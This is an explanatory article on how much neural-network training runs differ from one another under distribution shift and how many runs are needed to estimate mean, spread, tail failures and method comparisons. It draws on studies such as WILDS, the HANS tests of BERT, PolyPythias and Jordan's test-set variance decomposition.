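# How many training runs are needed to characterize a model's behavior under distribution shift

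## Training runs, random seeds and distribution shift

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called its weights. Training adjusts those weights to fit a body of examples. A training run is one complete execution of that process, and it yields one trained model. Training involves random choices, so a second run on the same data with the same settings yields a different model. The two models usually score about the same on test examples that resemble the training data, but their scores can differ widely on unfamiliar data, such as records from a new hospital or speech in a new accent. Measuring how a training method performs on unfamiliar data therefore requires more than one run, and because each run costs money, it matters how many are enough.

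### What happens in a run, and where chance enters

A classifier might receive a small image of tissue and output whether the tissue contains a tumor. Its training run begins with random weights. The training program takes a small batch of labeled images, computes the classifier's answers, measures how wrong they are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with batch after batch, usually passing through the whole training set several times, until a stopping rule ends the run.

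The training procedure is everything that defines how a model is trained except the random choices. It consists of the images, the network's design, the update rule and the settings. Jordan (2023) uses a similar definition in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*. Under this definition, a procedure defines a distribution of possible models, and a run is one draw from it.

Training involves several sources of randomness. The starting weights are random numbers. The program shuffles the images, so their order differs between runs. Many procedures also use augmentation, which randomly flips or crops each image to effectively enlarge the training set. Many use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the model does not rely too heavily on any one part. All four use a random number generator, and the random seed is the number that determines its output.

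The last source is rounding in ordinary addition. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real hardware keeps more digits, but graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which they combine the pieces depends on the chip and sometimes changes from one execution to the next. Summers and Dinneen (2021) point out in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* that no seed controls this source. In the GPU library they tested, users could only switch the nondeterminism off, which reduced speed by about 15%.

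Such tiny differences matter because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation (a measure of spread, defined below) of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points whichever source they varied, and 0.26 when they varied everything. GPU rounding alone produced about as much variation as new starting weights, as did changing a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent.

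*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that changing one weight early in training leads otherwise identical runs to different solutions, but found that pretrained networks, which have already been trained at length on other data, are orders of magnitude more stable. This stability varies a great deal between tasks, and more pretraining reduced it for some language models.

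For these reasons, it is better to count training runs, each with fresh random choices, than seeds. Two runs with the same seed can differ if GPU rounding varies between them. The same seed also produces different random numbers on different kinds of chip, as Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*. Their project built a language model whose every training step anyone can replay, bit for bit, on ordinary hardware. This is valuable for auditing, but a perfect replay repeats the same random choices, so it gives no information about how the model would turn out with different ones.

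### The new hospital

Developers normally test a model in-distribution, on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. For the tumor classifier, that means new images from the hospitals that supplied the training images. Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the training data and the data the model is later tested or used on. For example, another hospital may stain its slides differently or use a different scanner.

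Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) compiled *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with real-world shifts. For one of them, Camelyon17, they trained a classifier on about 302,000 image patches from three Dutch hospitals and tested it on about 85,000 patches from another hospital, which they chose because its images looked the most different. Over ten runs, average accuracy was 93.2% in-distribution and 70.3% at the new hospital. The new hospital's images might have been harder to classify, so they moved one of its ten slides into the training set and retested on the other nine. Average accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that the shift was the main cause of the drop.

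At the new hospital, the ten runs had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a developer who had trained the model only once could easily have reported 64% or 77%.

Such scatter may arise because the training images don't fully determine which features a classifier should use. Suppose tumors in the training hospitals differ from healthy tissue both in cell shape and in some incidental feature of color. Classifiers that rely on either one will score equally well on held-out images from those hospitals, but only the shape-based classifier will still work at a hospital with a different stain. The training procedure favors neither, so the random choices in each run determine which classifier it produces.

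The term "underspecified" comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). It describes a training procedure that can return many models that score equally in-distribution but behave differently elsewhere. Let R_P(f) be the error rate of model f on the training distribution P, and R_Q(f) its error rate on a shifted distribution Q. An underspecified procedure can return models f₁ and f₂ with R_P(f₁) ≈ R_P(f₂) even though R_Q(f₁) and R_Q(f₂) differ widely.

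A tester needs a stress test to expose the difference. A stress test is a test set built to check one required behavior under shift. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined, and they describe three kinds of stress test. For the tumor classifier, a tester could compare accuracy across groups of patients, measure accuracy on images from another hospital, or recolor each image and check whether the answer stays the same.

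Some failures under shift have a different cause. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against 1.2% from the other. Knowing the hospital therefore helped to predict the disease, and the networks could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. A model that ignored the hospital would score worse in-distribution. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and it should recur across runs. Retraining does not fix it, whereas retraining with an underspecified procedure may well produce a good model. A single run that scores 70% at a new hospital does not show which kind of failure occurred.

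*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) calls Camelyon17 "severely underspecified", based on the variation in results across random seeds.

That evidence doesn't quite justify the label, because the ten runs also varied in in-distribution accuracy, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) provide a clearer case in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted one pretrained speech recognition model six times, changing only the seed. Word error rates on held-out speech from the training source differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, which comes from a different source, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the best in-distribution score did worst.

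### One trained model, or the procedure that made it

Suppose a hospital is about to buy a tumor classifier. Its staff test the classifier on 10,000 of the hospital's own images and find that it gets 83% right. This test is sound for their purpose because they will use only this set of weights and want to know how accurate it is on their images. The sample is the 10,000 images, so they don't need a second training run.

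Now suppose the developer writes that its training procedure produces classifiers that reach 83% at new hospitals. This claim is about the procedure rather than one classifier, so the relevant sample is the set of training runs, and the developer has only one. Another run might have scored 64%. Testing the same classifier on a million images would measure its score more precisely but would not show how much scores vary between runs.

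Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, measured how often comparing single training runs can make identical methods look different. They took one procedure for labeling words in text, such as names and events, and trained 100,000 models with it on each of seven tasks. They then split the models into two groups, treated the groups as if they came from different methods, and compared them in pairs with a standard significance test. Because the method was the same, a valid comparison of methods should have found a significant difference in about 5% of pairs. The test found one in 11% to 34% of pairs, depending on the task. One model in a pair often really was better than the other, so the significance test was not at fault. The mistake is to conclude that the better model came from a better method.

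Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, make the same distinction between an "artifact" and a "procedure". Researchers still tend to ignore this distinction. Ginjala and colleagues, for example, report that studies of fairness in speech recognition typically train one system per configuration. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) notes that comparing two recipes from one run each assumes that running the first recipe again would return the same score.

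### Five scores

Say the developer trains the tumor classifier five times. All five models score about 95% in-distribution. At the new hospital they score 72, 83, 64, 76 and 70%. (These numbers are invented.)

The mean of the five results is 73%. It estimates the procedure's true mean, the average over all the runs the procedure could produce.

The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically lie from the mean. The differences from the mean of 73 are −1, 10, −9, 3 and −3, and their squares add up to 200. Dividing 200 by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 50. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, or 7.1 points. "Spread" will mean the standard deviation unless another measure is named.

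The standard error measures how far the mean of five runs is likely to be from the true mean. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 7.1/√5, or 3.2 points.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. If the developer repeated the experiment many times, with five fresh runs each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true mean. With many runs, the range extends about two standard errors either side of the mean. Five runs need a larger multiplier because they give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. NIST, the US standards institute, advises that a multiplier of 2 may be inadequate below about 11 degrees of freedom, which here means below about 12 runs. For five runs with roughly bell-shaped scores, the right multiplier is 2.78, so the interval is 73 ± 8.8, or about 64 to 82%.

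A quantile is the score below which a given fraction of runs falls. The 50% quantile, or median, is 72%. The 5% quantile is the score that only one run in twenty falls below. Five runs are too few to locate it, and the lowest score, 64%, is only the worst of those five. Assuming a bell curve would put the 5% quantile at about 61%, but scores under shift may not follow one.

People often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, but adding runs affects the two very differently. The table uses 7.1 points as the procedure's assumed true standard deviation.

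| Runs | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.1 | 3.2 | ± 8.8 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 1.6 | ± 3.3 |
| 80 | 7.1 | 0.8 | ± 1.6 |
| 320 | 7.1 | 0.4 | ± 0.8 |

Quadrupling the number of runs halves the standard error, because lucky and unlucky runs increasingly cancel out in the average. The standard deviation does not tend to shrink with more runs. Its estimate jumps around at first (it is 7.8, 9.5, 7.9 and 7.1 after two, three, four and five of the invented runs) and then settles near the training procedure's true value. Habibzadeh (2025) notes in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* that many authors report the standard error because it makes their data look less variable.

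For a hospital that will receive one model, the standard deviation is the figure that matters. After 320 runs the developer would know the average to within a point, but the next model could still easily score seven points below it. In the real Camelyon17 results, ten runs with a standard deviation of 6.4 points give a standard error of 2.0. The mean of 70.3% is therefore known to within about 4.6 points, but averaging doesn't reduce the spread of single runs.

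### Four questions in one

"How many runs are needed?" has no single answer, because characterizing a model's behavior under shift can mean at least four things:

- How many runs fix the mean? This is the question for someone who wants the procedure's typical accuracy at a new hospital, and the answer depends on the spread and on how narrow an interval they want.
- How many runs fix the spread? Someone who needs to know how much one model may differ from the next has to estimate the 7.1 itself, and five runs do that poorly.
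- How many runs reveal the bad tail? A developer may care most about the rare run that fails badly. Five runs will usually include no example of a failure that strikes one run in twenty.
- How many runs settle a comparison of two methods? If a rival procedure averages 76% against 73%, the answer depends on the size of that gap relative to the spread of both methods, and on whether their runs can be matched in pairs.

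## How much equally accurate runs differ under shift

The answers to all four questions depend on how much runs' scores vary under shift and on the pattern those scores form. Researchers have measured both by repeating one training procedure, from three times to more than two hundred. The scores differ by only a point or two on some stress tests but cover most of the range from 0 to 100% on others.

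### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known measurement used BERT, a language model that Google pretrained on a large body of text and released in 2018. Users adapt BERT to a task by fine-tuning, a shorter second round of training on labeled examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference. In this task, the model classifies whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

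All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights. McCoy and colleagues varied only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three labels. They suspected that repeating the pretraining for each run would have made the runs differ even more.

The runs were almost interchangeable in-distribution. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs, and two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. All 100 models got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs right and the same 526 wrong.

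The stress test was HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shortcuts. In MNLI, when one sentence implies another, the two tend to share many words, so a model can do well by looking for shared words and ignoring grammar. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does. HANS covers three such shortcuts, each with five types of sentence pair on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, for 30 subcategories in total.

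On simple pairs with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 runs. HANS has only two possible answers, implied or not implied, so guessing would score 50%. A model that scores 0% has applied the shortcut to every pair.

| HANS subcategory | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Extra prepositional phrase, shortcut wrong | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
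| Clause after a word such as "unless", shortcut wrong | 14% | 41% | 70% | 12 |
| Passive sentence, shortcut wrong | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |
| Passive sentence, shortcut right | 99% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Most of HANS looked like the last two rows, with a spread of 2 points or less on at least 20 of the 30 subcategories. Nearly every model scored close to 100% where the shortcut gives the right answer, and every model scored close to 0% on passives where it gives the wrong answer. A small spread therefore means that the runs behave alike, but they may all behave badly. Scores near either end of the scale also have little room to vary. If the mean is 1%, the spread cannot exceed about 10 points.

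Averaging over subcategories can hide the variation. Accuracy on the "unless" pairs had a spread of 12 points, but accuracy on the whole group of five subcategories they belong to had a spread of only 4. Spread depends on both the training procedure and the behavior being measured, so a number of runs that is ample for one behavior may be far too small for another.

Earlier experiments had also found runs that diverged like this. McCoy and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which 50 networks all scored above 99% in-distribution on an artificial symbol-replacement task, but scored from about 0% to over 90% on the most variable stress test. In such experiments, however, researchers deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training sets, whereas MNLI consists of ordinary English and was not designed to produce the effect.

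### Images, language and medical records

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues ran similar experiments on a much wider range of systems. They aimed to detect underspecification rather than measure it fully, which helps explain why some of their run counts are small.

| System | Runs | Variation on the ordinary test | Variation on the stress test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 50 | Spread 0.11 points | Spread 0.2 (ObjectNet) to 2.4 (pixelated) | 2 to 22 |
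| BiT, photographs | 30 | Spread 0.09 points | Spread 0.2 (brightness) to 1.9 (contrast) | 2 to 21 |
| Eye disease | 10 | Smaller | Larger on a new camera type | Difference has p = 0.007 |
| Skin conditions | 10 | Smaller | Larger on one skin type | Difference has p = 0.03 |
| BERT, sentence similarity | 100 | Range 0.03 | Range 0.4 | 13 |
| BERT, pronouns | 100 | Range 0.005 | Range 0.25 | 50 |
| Kidney injury | 15 | Range 2.0 points | Wider | Shown as a plot |

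The first two rows give the clearest comparisons. Both systems classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet alone, while the larger BiT network started from weights pretrained on another 300 million images. D'Amour and colleagues tested them on ImageNet-C, which adds artificial damage such as blur, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. Runs that differed by a tenth of a point on clean images differed by up to 20 times as much on damaged ones. Accuracy varied most under pixelation for ResNet-50 and under altered contrast for BiT, so a ranking of shifts by variability for one training procedure may not hold for another.

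A run's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its accuracy on damaged ones, and a good score on one type of damage did not predict a good score on another. On ObjectNet, accuracy varied modestly between runs, but by more than chance alone would produce. The differences on ordinary ImageNet were no larger than chance would produce, which fits Jordan's finding that such differences come mostly from the finite test set when networks train for long enough.

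The medical imaging results are weaker evidence. The new camera's test set had 287 images, against 3,712 in the ordinary test set, and scores vary more on a small set even if the models are equally good. D'Amour and colleagues allowed for this and still found a larger spread on the new camera. For skin conditions, they found clear excess spread in one of the four skin types they tested (p = 0.03). One such result in four tests could easily be due to chance, and they call the analysis exploratory.

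For the two BERT rows, the ratios compare different quantities. In the similarity task, the ordinary score measures how well the model's ratings of sentence pairs match human ratings. The stress test measures the correlation between the model's gender-profession associations and US employment statistics, where 0 means no relationship. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across runs that did the main task about equally well. The ratio of 13 has no precise meaning, but the result shows that a model can learn the task without relying heavily on the stereotype.

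The kidney experiment used hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Its 15 runs consisted of five seeds for each of three network designs, so the differences between runs reflect both chance and design. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between runs. In two runs of the same design, the shift reversed many of each model's decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. Total scores would not show this difference, because two models' scores can fall by the same amount while their errors affect different patients.

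### From almost no scatter to 83 points

Most of these systems date from 2020 or earlier, and later work has found both larger and smaller effects. The largest comes from *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). A certificate of local robustness is a proof that no sufficiently small change to an input can alter the model's answer. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a spread of 28.8 points, and the best and worst runs were 83 points apart. The paper compares this with an earlier result for ImageNet accuracy, where 50 seeds had a spread of 0.1 points and a range of 0.5. The comparison is loose, since certificates concern the worst possible small change to an input, not a shift such as a new hospital or a new camera.

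At the other extreme, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found minimal variation between seeds for five kinds of model on three tabular (spreadsheet-like) datasets with real shifts. This is a counterexample to the idea that shift always makes runs differ. However, each repeat was a full search through 100 rounds of tuning, and choosing a model from so many candidates may have reduced some of the random variation that single training runs would show.

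The choice of update rule may matter too. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports results from three seeds for each of several rules. On PACS, which tests image classifiers on a visual style absent from their training data, Adam reached 81.2, 87.1 and 85.7% accuracy, while stochastic gradient descent with momentum reached 86.5, 86.5 and 87.7%. Adam's scores varied much more, but three runs are too few to establish that it is less stable. If both rules' scores followed bell curves with equal spreads, sample variances at least this unequal would occur about one time in nine.

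In the same paper, the seed had little effect on results for Amazon-WILDS, a dataset of product reviews in which the test reviews come from new customers. The spread was 0.7 to 0.8 points, compared with 6.4 points at the new hospital in Camelyon17, the tumor dataset from the same WILDS collection. Because the spread differs this much between datasets, a tester cannot plan around one typical value for distribution shift.

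### Why the shape matters

The standard deviation describes the scatter well if the scores form a rough bell curve. Suppose instead that four runs in five score 90% at a new hospital and the fifth scores 10%. The mean is 74% and the standard deviation is 32 points. No run scores near 74%, and one standard deviation above the mean is 106%, which is impossible. Neither number shows that one run in five fails, which is what the hospital needs to know. A small set of runs may also include none of the failing ones, making the training procedure look excellent.

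The largest survey of how often scores depart from a bell curve is *Measuring deep learning performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026). Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments on image classification and forecasting with 100 seeds each (18,600 runs). Of the 122 score distributions whose shape they analyzed, 71 failed a standard test for a bell curve, including 59 of 94 in forecasting and 12 of 28 in image classification. With 100 runs, the test can detect small departures, so they also measured the size of the departures. They judged 39 to be substantial, 37 of them in forecasting.

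Unusually bad runs were also more common in forecasting. A common rule takes the range that holds the middle half of the scores and counts a score as an outlier if it falls outside that range by more than 1.5 times the range's width. If scores followed a bell curve, about 0.3 runs per 100 would be bad outliers. Coakley and Gundersen found 1.0 per 100 in image classification and 2.83 in forecasting. Larger models were not consistently more or less variable. Longer training reduced the variation between runs for some models and increased it for others. For one small image classifier, the gap between the best and worst of 100 runs shrank from 11 points after 10 passes through the data to about 1 point after 200. For the forecasting model Autoformer, the gap tripled over ten passes.

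These experiments used standard test sets, not stress tests. They show that even on standard test sets, it is unsafe to assume that results across runs follow a bell curve. Under shift, the results can deviate from a bell curve much more.

### High and low clusters

In some stress tests, the runs fall into two groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained enough runs to see the groups clearly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. The smallest models always failed on the longer sums. Above a certain size, some runs succeeded and others failed, with few in between. Runs on a counting task, with 250 seeds for each size, also fell into two groups.

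A third experiment tested which grammar rule models learn for forming questions. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, an English speaker moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, giving "Will the dog that can bark run?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary, giving "Can the dog that bark will run?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions for which both rules give the same answer, along with other sentences that hint at the correct rule to varying degrees. They then tested the models on sentences where the rules disagree, so a model scores 100% if it follows the correct rule and 0% if it follows the cruder one.

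They trained 80 runs for each setting. With three layers, the models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models were better on average and each was more consistent, but one run could score 100% and another 0%. This is a nearly pure case of underspecification, because the training questions did not determine which rule to learn. Since the language was artificial and the training set deliberately ambiguous, the result shows that runs can differ this much, but not how often they do.

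The fourth experiment came closer to practical language models. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, and replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 80 runs of the model with half a billion weights split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other scoring at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The low group had failed to learn the answer format, so the split mostly reflected whether a model could produce a valid answer. Every run of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored around 25% or above.

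This last test did not involve much of a shift, because the training mixture included MMLU questions. Replacing the last layers of a finished model also only approximates training a language model again from the beginning, though it takes less compute. The result supports the claim that clusters can occur in models of this size, but it cannot show that complete, independent pretraining runs would split in the same way.

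### How two clusters can look like a sudden jump

Researchers have long argued about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. They usually train one model of each size and plot its score, which can be misleading if runs of the same size fall into two clusters.

Say that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and that the chance of success rises steadily with model size:

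| Model size | Chance of success | Mean of many runs | One possible single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| Medium | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| Large | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| Very large | 80% | 73% | 90% |

These numbers are invented. The mean rises by 17 points at each step. The single-run score rises from 5% to 90% between the medium and large models, so a reader who saw only the single runs would conclude that the ability requires a large model. With different seeds, the jump could have come earlier or later, or the score could have risen and then fallen.

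Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in the addition task. The most common score jumped at a particular size, while the average and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. There was still one real threshold, a minimum size below which no run succeeded and above which the cluster of high scores appeared abruptly. That size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

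The clusters in the addition, grammar and MMLU experiments remained when Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error, based on how little probability the model gave to the correct output. They did this because some critics attribute emergence to the scoring. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that steadily improves on each digit can appear to improve all at once. By contrast, the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, formed a single smooth hump across 80 runs of the language model. A developer who watched only the training loss would not have seen that the runs had split.

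Runs of image models can also form clusters. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) tested whether image models could judge if two objects were the same. The models started from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and each configuration had five seeds. In the two configurations that generalized best, one or two of the five runs did much worse than the rest on all three stress tests, although the runs differed only in the order of the training examples. A gap among five runs could be due to chance, but that is less likely when the same runs fall behind on three different tests.

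### Separate regions of the loss landscape

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had released to learn why runs would settle into groups instead of spreading out evenly.

Their method relies on a picture of training as a walk downhill. Each possible setting of the weights is a point on a landscape, and the height at that point is the loss. A basin is a region of low ground. To find out whether two trained models, with weights θ_A and θ_B, lie in the same basin, one can walk in a straight line between them by mixing their weights:

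θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α from 0 to 1.

If the loss stays low all the way, the models share a basin. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest value of

L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss on held-out MNLI examples. If both models have a loss of 0.4 and the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.7, there is a barrier at least 0.3 high. Juneja and colleagues used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line as the distance between two models, and then grouped the models by distance.

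The models fell into two groups, one that did well on the word-overlap part of HANS and one that did badly. Models in the same group mostly had no barrier between them, but high barriers separated the two groups. The larger group was sensitive to grammatical structure, while the smaller one behaved as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words.

Neither group did better on every test. HANS also tests a shortcut that depends on grammar, in which a model assumes that a sentence implies any complete phrase inside it. The models that ignored grammar tended to do better on that test. A developer who picks a run for its score on one stress test could therefore choose one that does worse on another.

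Juneja and colleagues saw a similar split in models they trained to detect duplicate questions. Some of these models moved toward the larger group as training went on, but those near the center of the smaller group became more firmly part of it, so extra training would not have moved them out.

Models near the boundary between the clusters behave a little like those in the other cluster, and cluster membership explains only part of the long tail of HANS scores. The clusters also differ in ordinary MNLI accuracy, although all 100 models are within about a point of each other. Earlier work on image classifiers had generally found that all runs reach the same basin, at least after researchers matched up equivalent neurons. Separate basins are a plausible explanation for clusters in some language tasks, but they have not explained scatter under shift in general.

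### The case for stability

A large pretraining experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. The seed determined both the random starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Each run processed about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

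Average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice benchmarks was similar across seeds, and so was the course of learning. Van der Wal and colleagues identified two outliers among the 50 runs, both at the largest size. Both had spikes in the training loss and finished with lower benchmark scores. Unlike the BERT results, these failures were visible in the loss curve, so a developer could have caught them without a stress test.

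Two out of ten is still a high failure rate for the largest models in the experiment. With so few runs, the true rate could be much lower or higher, and the smaller models' results help little in estimating it because none of their 40 runs failed this way.

The models also agreed with each other less than their similar scores suggest. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

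κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The runs ended at about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to 62.5% of them. The 100 BERT models agreed on 93.1% of MNLI labels, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9 if the three labels are equally common. Part of the difference in kappa is unavoidable, because accurate models must often agree. Still, the pretrained models had similar total scores while getting different questions right.

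### Metric, shift or stage of training

There are three obvious ways to reconcile PolyPythias with the experiments that found large differences.

Average accuracy explains some of it, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, and the moderate kappa shows that this happened. Several of the benchmarks were also too hard for models of this size. All the models scored at about chance level on four of the eight tasks, and scores there will look stable whatever the models have learned. But McCoy and colleagues also used plain accuracy, and they found enormous differences on HANS.

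The stage of training seems to be a poor explanation for why runs differed more in the BERT experiment, which varied only the fine-tuning, than in PolyPythias, which varied the pretraining. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times, changing only the seed, and scored the results on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes. The overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, which differed in size, design and training data. Zhao and colleagues also trained their grammar models from scratch, and the scores ranged from 0% to 100%.

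The remaining difference is the shift, which probably matters most. The benchmarks in PolyPythias are broad collections of questions, and no single shortcut decides most of the answers. A HANS subcategory tests a single decision on which two strategies give opposite answers. The PolyPythias benchmarks resemble HANS less than they resemble the held-out MNLI pairs, on which the 100 BERT models also looked very stable.

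PolyPythias seeds varied a lot on gender-bias measures, the closest thing in that study to a stress test. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute the variation to small or unreliable benchmarks rather than real differences between the models. They may be right, since a short test can make identical models look different. D'Amour and colleagues read their own stereotype results as a sign of underspecification, although with only five pretrained models they had little evidence.

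Van der Wal and colleagues have released all 50 runs, which could help resolve the disagreement. Anyone can score them on tests where different grammatical strategies give different answers, with enough examples in each subcategory to keep test-set noise small. If the scores of runs that match on benchmarks then form distinct groups, the choice of test explains most of the disagreement. If the scores remain similar, pretraining on a large and varied body of text may do more to keep runs consistent than the experiments on BERT and small grammar models suggest.

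## Telling real differences between runs from test-set noise

Suppose two tumor classifiers each label 80% of all images from a new hospital correctly but fail on different ones. On a test set of 400 images, one might score 82% and the other 78% because the set happens to contain more images that the second gets wrong than images that the first gets wrong. This is test-set noise, the variation in scores that exists only because the test set is finite. The true between-run variance is the variance that would remain if the test set were infinitely large, and its square root is the true spread.

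Raw scores mix real differences between runs with test-set noise. This is partly why van der Wal and colleagues could attribute their gender-bias results to small benchmarks, while D'Amour and colleagues took similar results as a sign of underspecification. Keller Jordan derived a way to separate the two in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions* (2023; ICLR 2024).

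### Splitting the variance

For each run, let eᵢ be 1 if the model gets test example i wrong and 0 if it gets it right. The run's error rate on n examples is the average of the eᵢ. The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, divided by n²:

Var(error rate) = (1/n²) × [Σᵢ Var(eᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(eᵢ, eⱼ)].

The first sum has n terms, and each measures how much the runs disagree about one example. If a share p of runs get the example wrong, the variance is p(1 − p). This is zero when all runs agree and largest when they split evenly.

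The second sum has n(n − 1) terms. Each measures whether the runs that fail on one example also tend to fail on another. If some runs really are better than others, they fail less often on examples in general, so these covariances are positive on average. If all runs are equally good, the covariances average out to zero. Jordan proved that the average covariance between two randomly chosen examples is exactly the true between-run variance. Substituting this into the formula gives the decomposition:

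expected test-set variance = (1 − 1/n) × true between-run variance + (1/n) × average per-example variance.

"Expected" here means averaged over random draws of a test set of size n. The second term is the noise, which shrinks as n grows, while the first term hardly changes.

Test-set noise depends on how consistently runs fail on the same images, as well as on the error rate. If every run fails on the same 80 of 400 images, every run scores exactly 80%, with no noise. If each run instead has an independent 20% chance of failing on each image, the per-example variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.16/400), or 2.0 percentage points, even though every run is equally good.

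### Estimating the true spread

Rearranging the decomposition gives an estimator of the true between-run variance:

estimate = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance of the scores − (1/n²) × Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)].

It is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. To use it, a tester has to save which examples each run got wrong, not just the run's total score. With only K runs, the tester should divide by K − 1 when computing the observed variance and multiply each pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) by K/(K − 1), because a small sample understates both. The estimate equals the average covariance over all pairs of different test examples. (The appendix of Jordan's paper also prints a formula for this average, but it comes out twice too large.)

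Because this estimate is the difference between two uncertain numbers, it can be negative even though the true variance cannot. This happens when the runs score closer together than noise alone would typically put them. If scores follow a bell curve, five equally good runs give a negative estimate about 59% of the time. Even if the true variance is as large as the noise variance, five runs give a negative estimate about 26% of the time.

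*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), which uses the same kind of subtraction on repeated attempts at coding problems, notes that the estimate can be negative when the true component is near zero. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, reports negative estimates as zero. That is reasonable for a single result, but an average over many stress tests should include the negative values, since replacing them with zeros would raise it. A negative estimate from five runs is weak evidence that the runs are equally good.

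A quick check needs only two scores per run, one on each half of a randomly split test set. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the true between-run variance. The full estimator estimates the same variance with less error because it uses every pair of examples.

### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Jordan tested these ideas on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 test images. The experiment included 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths, from no training to 64 passes through the data.

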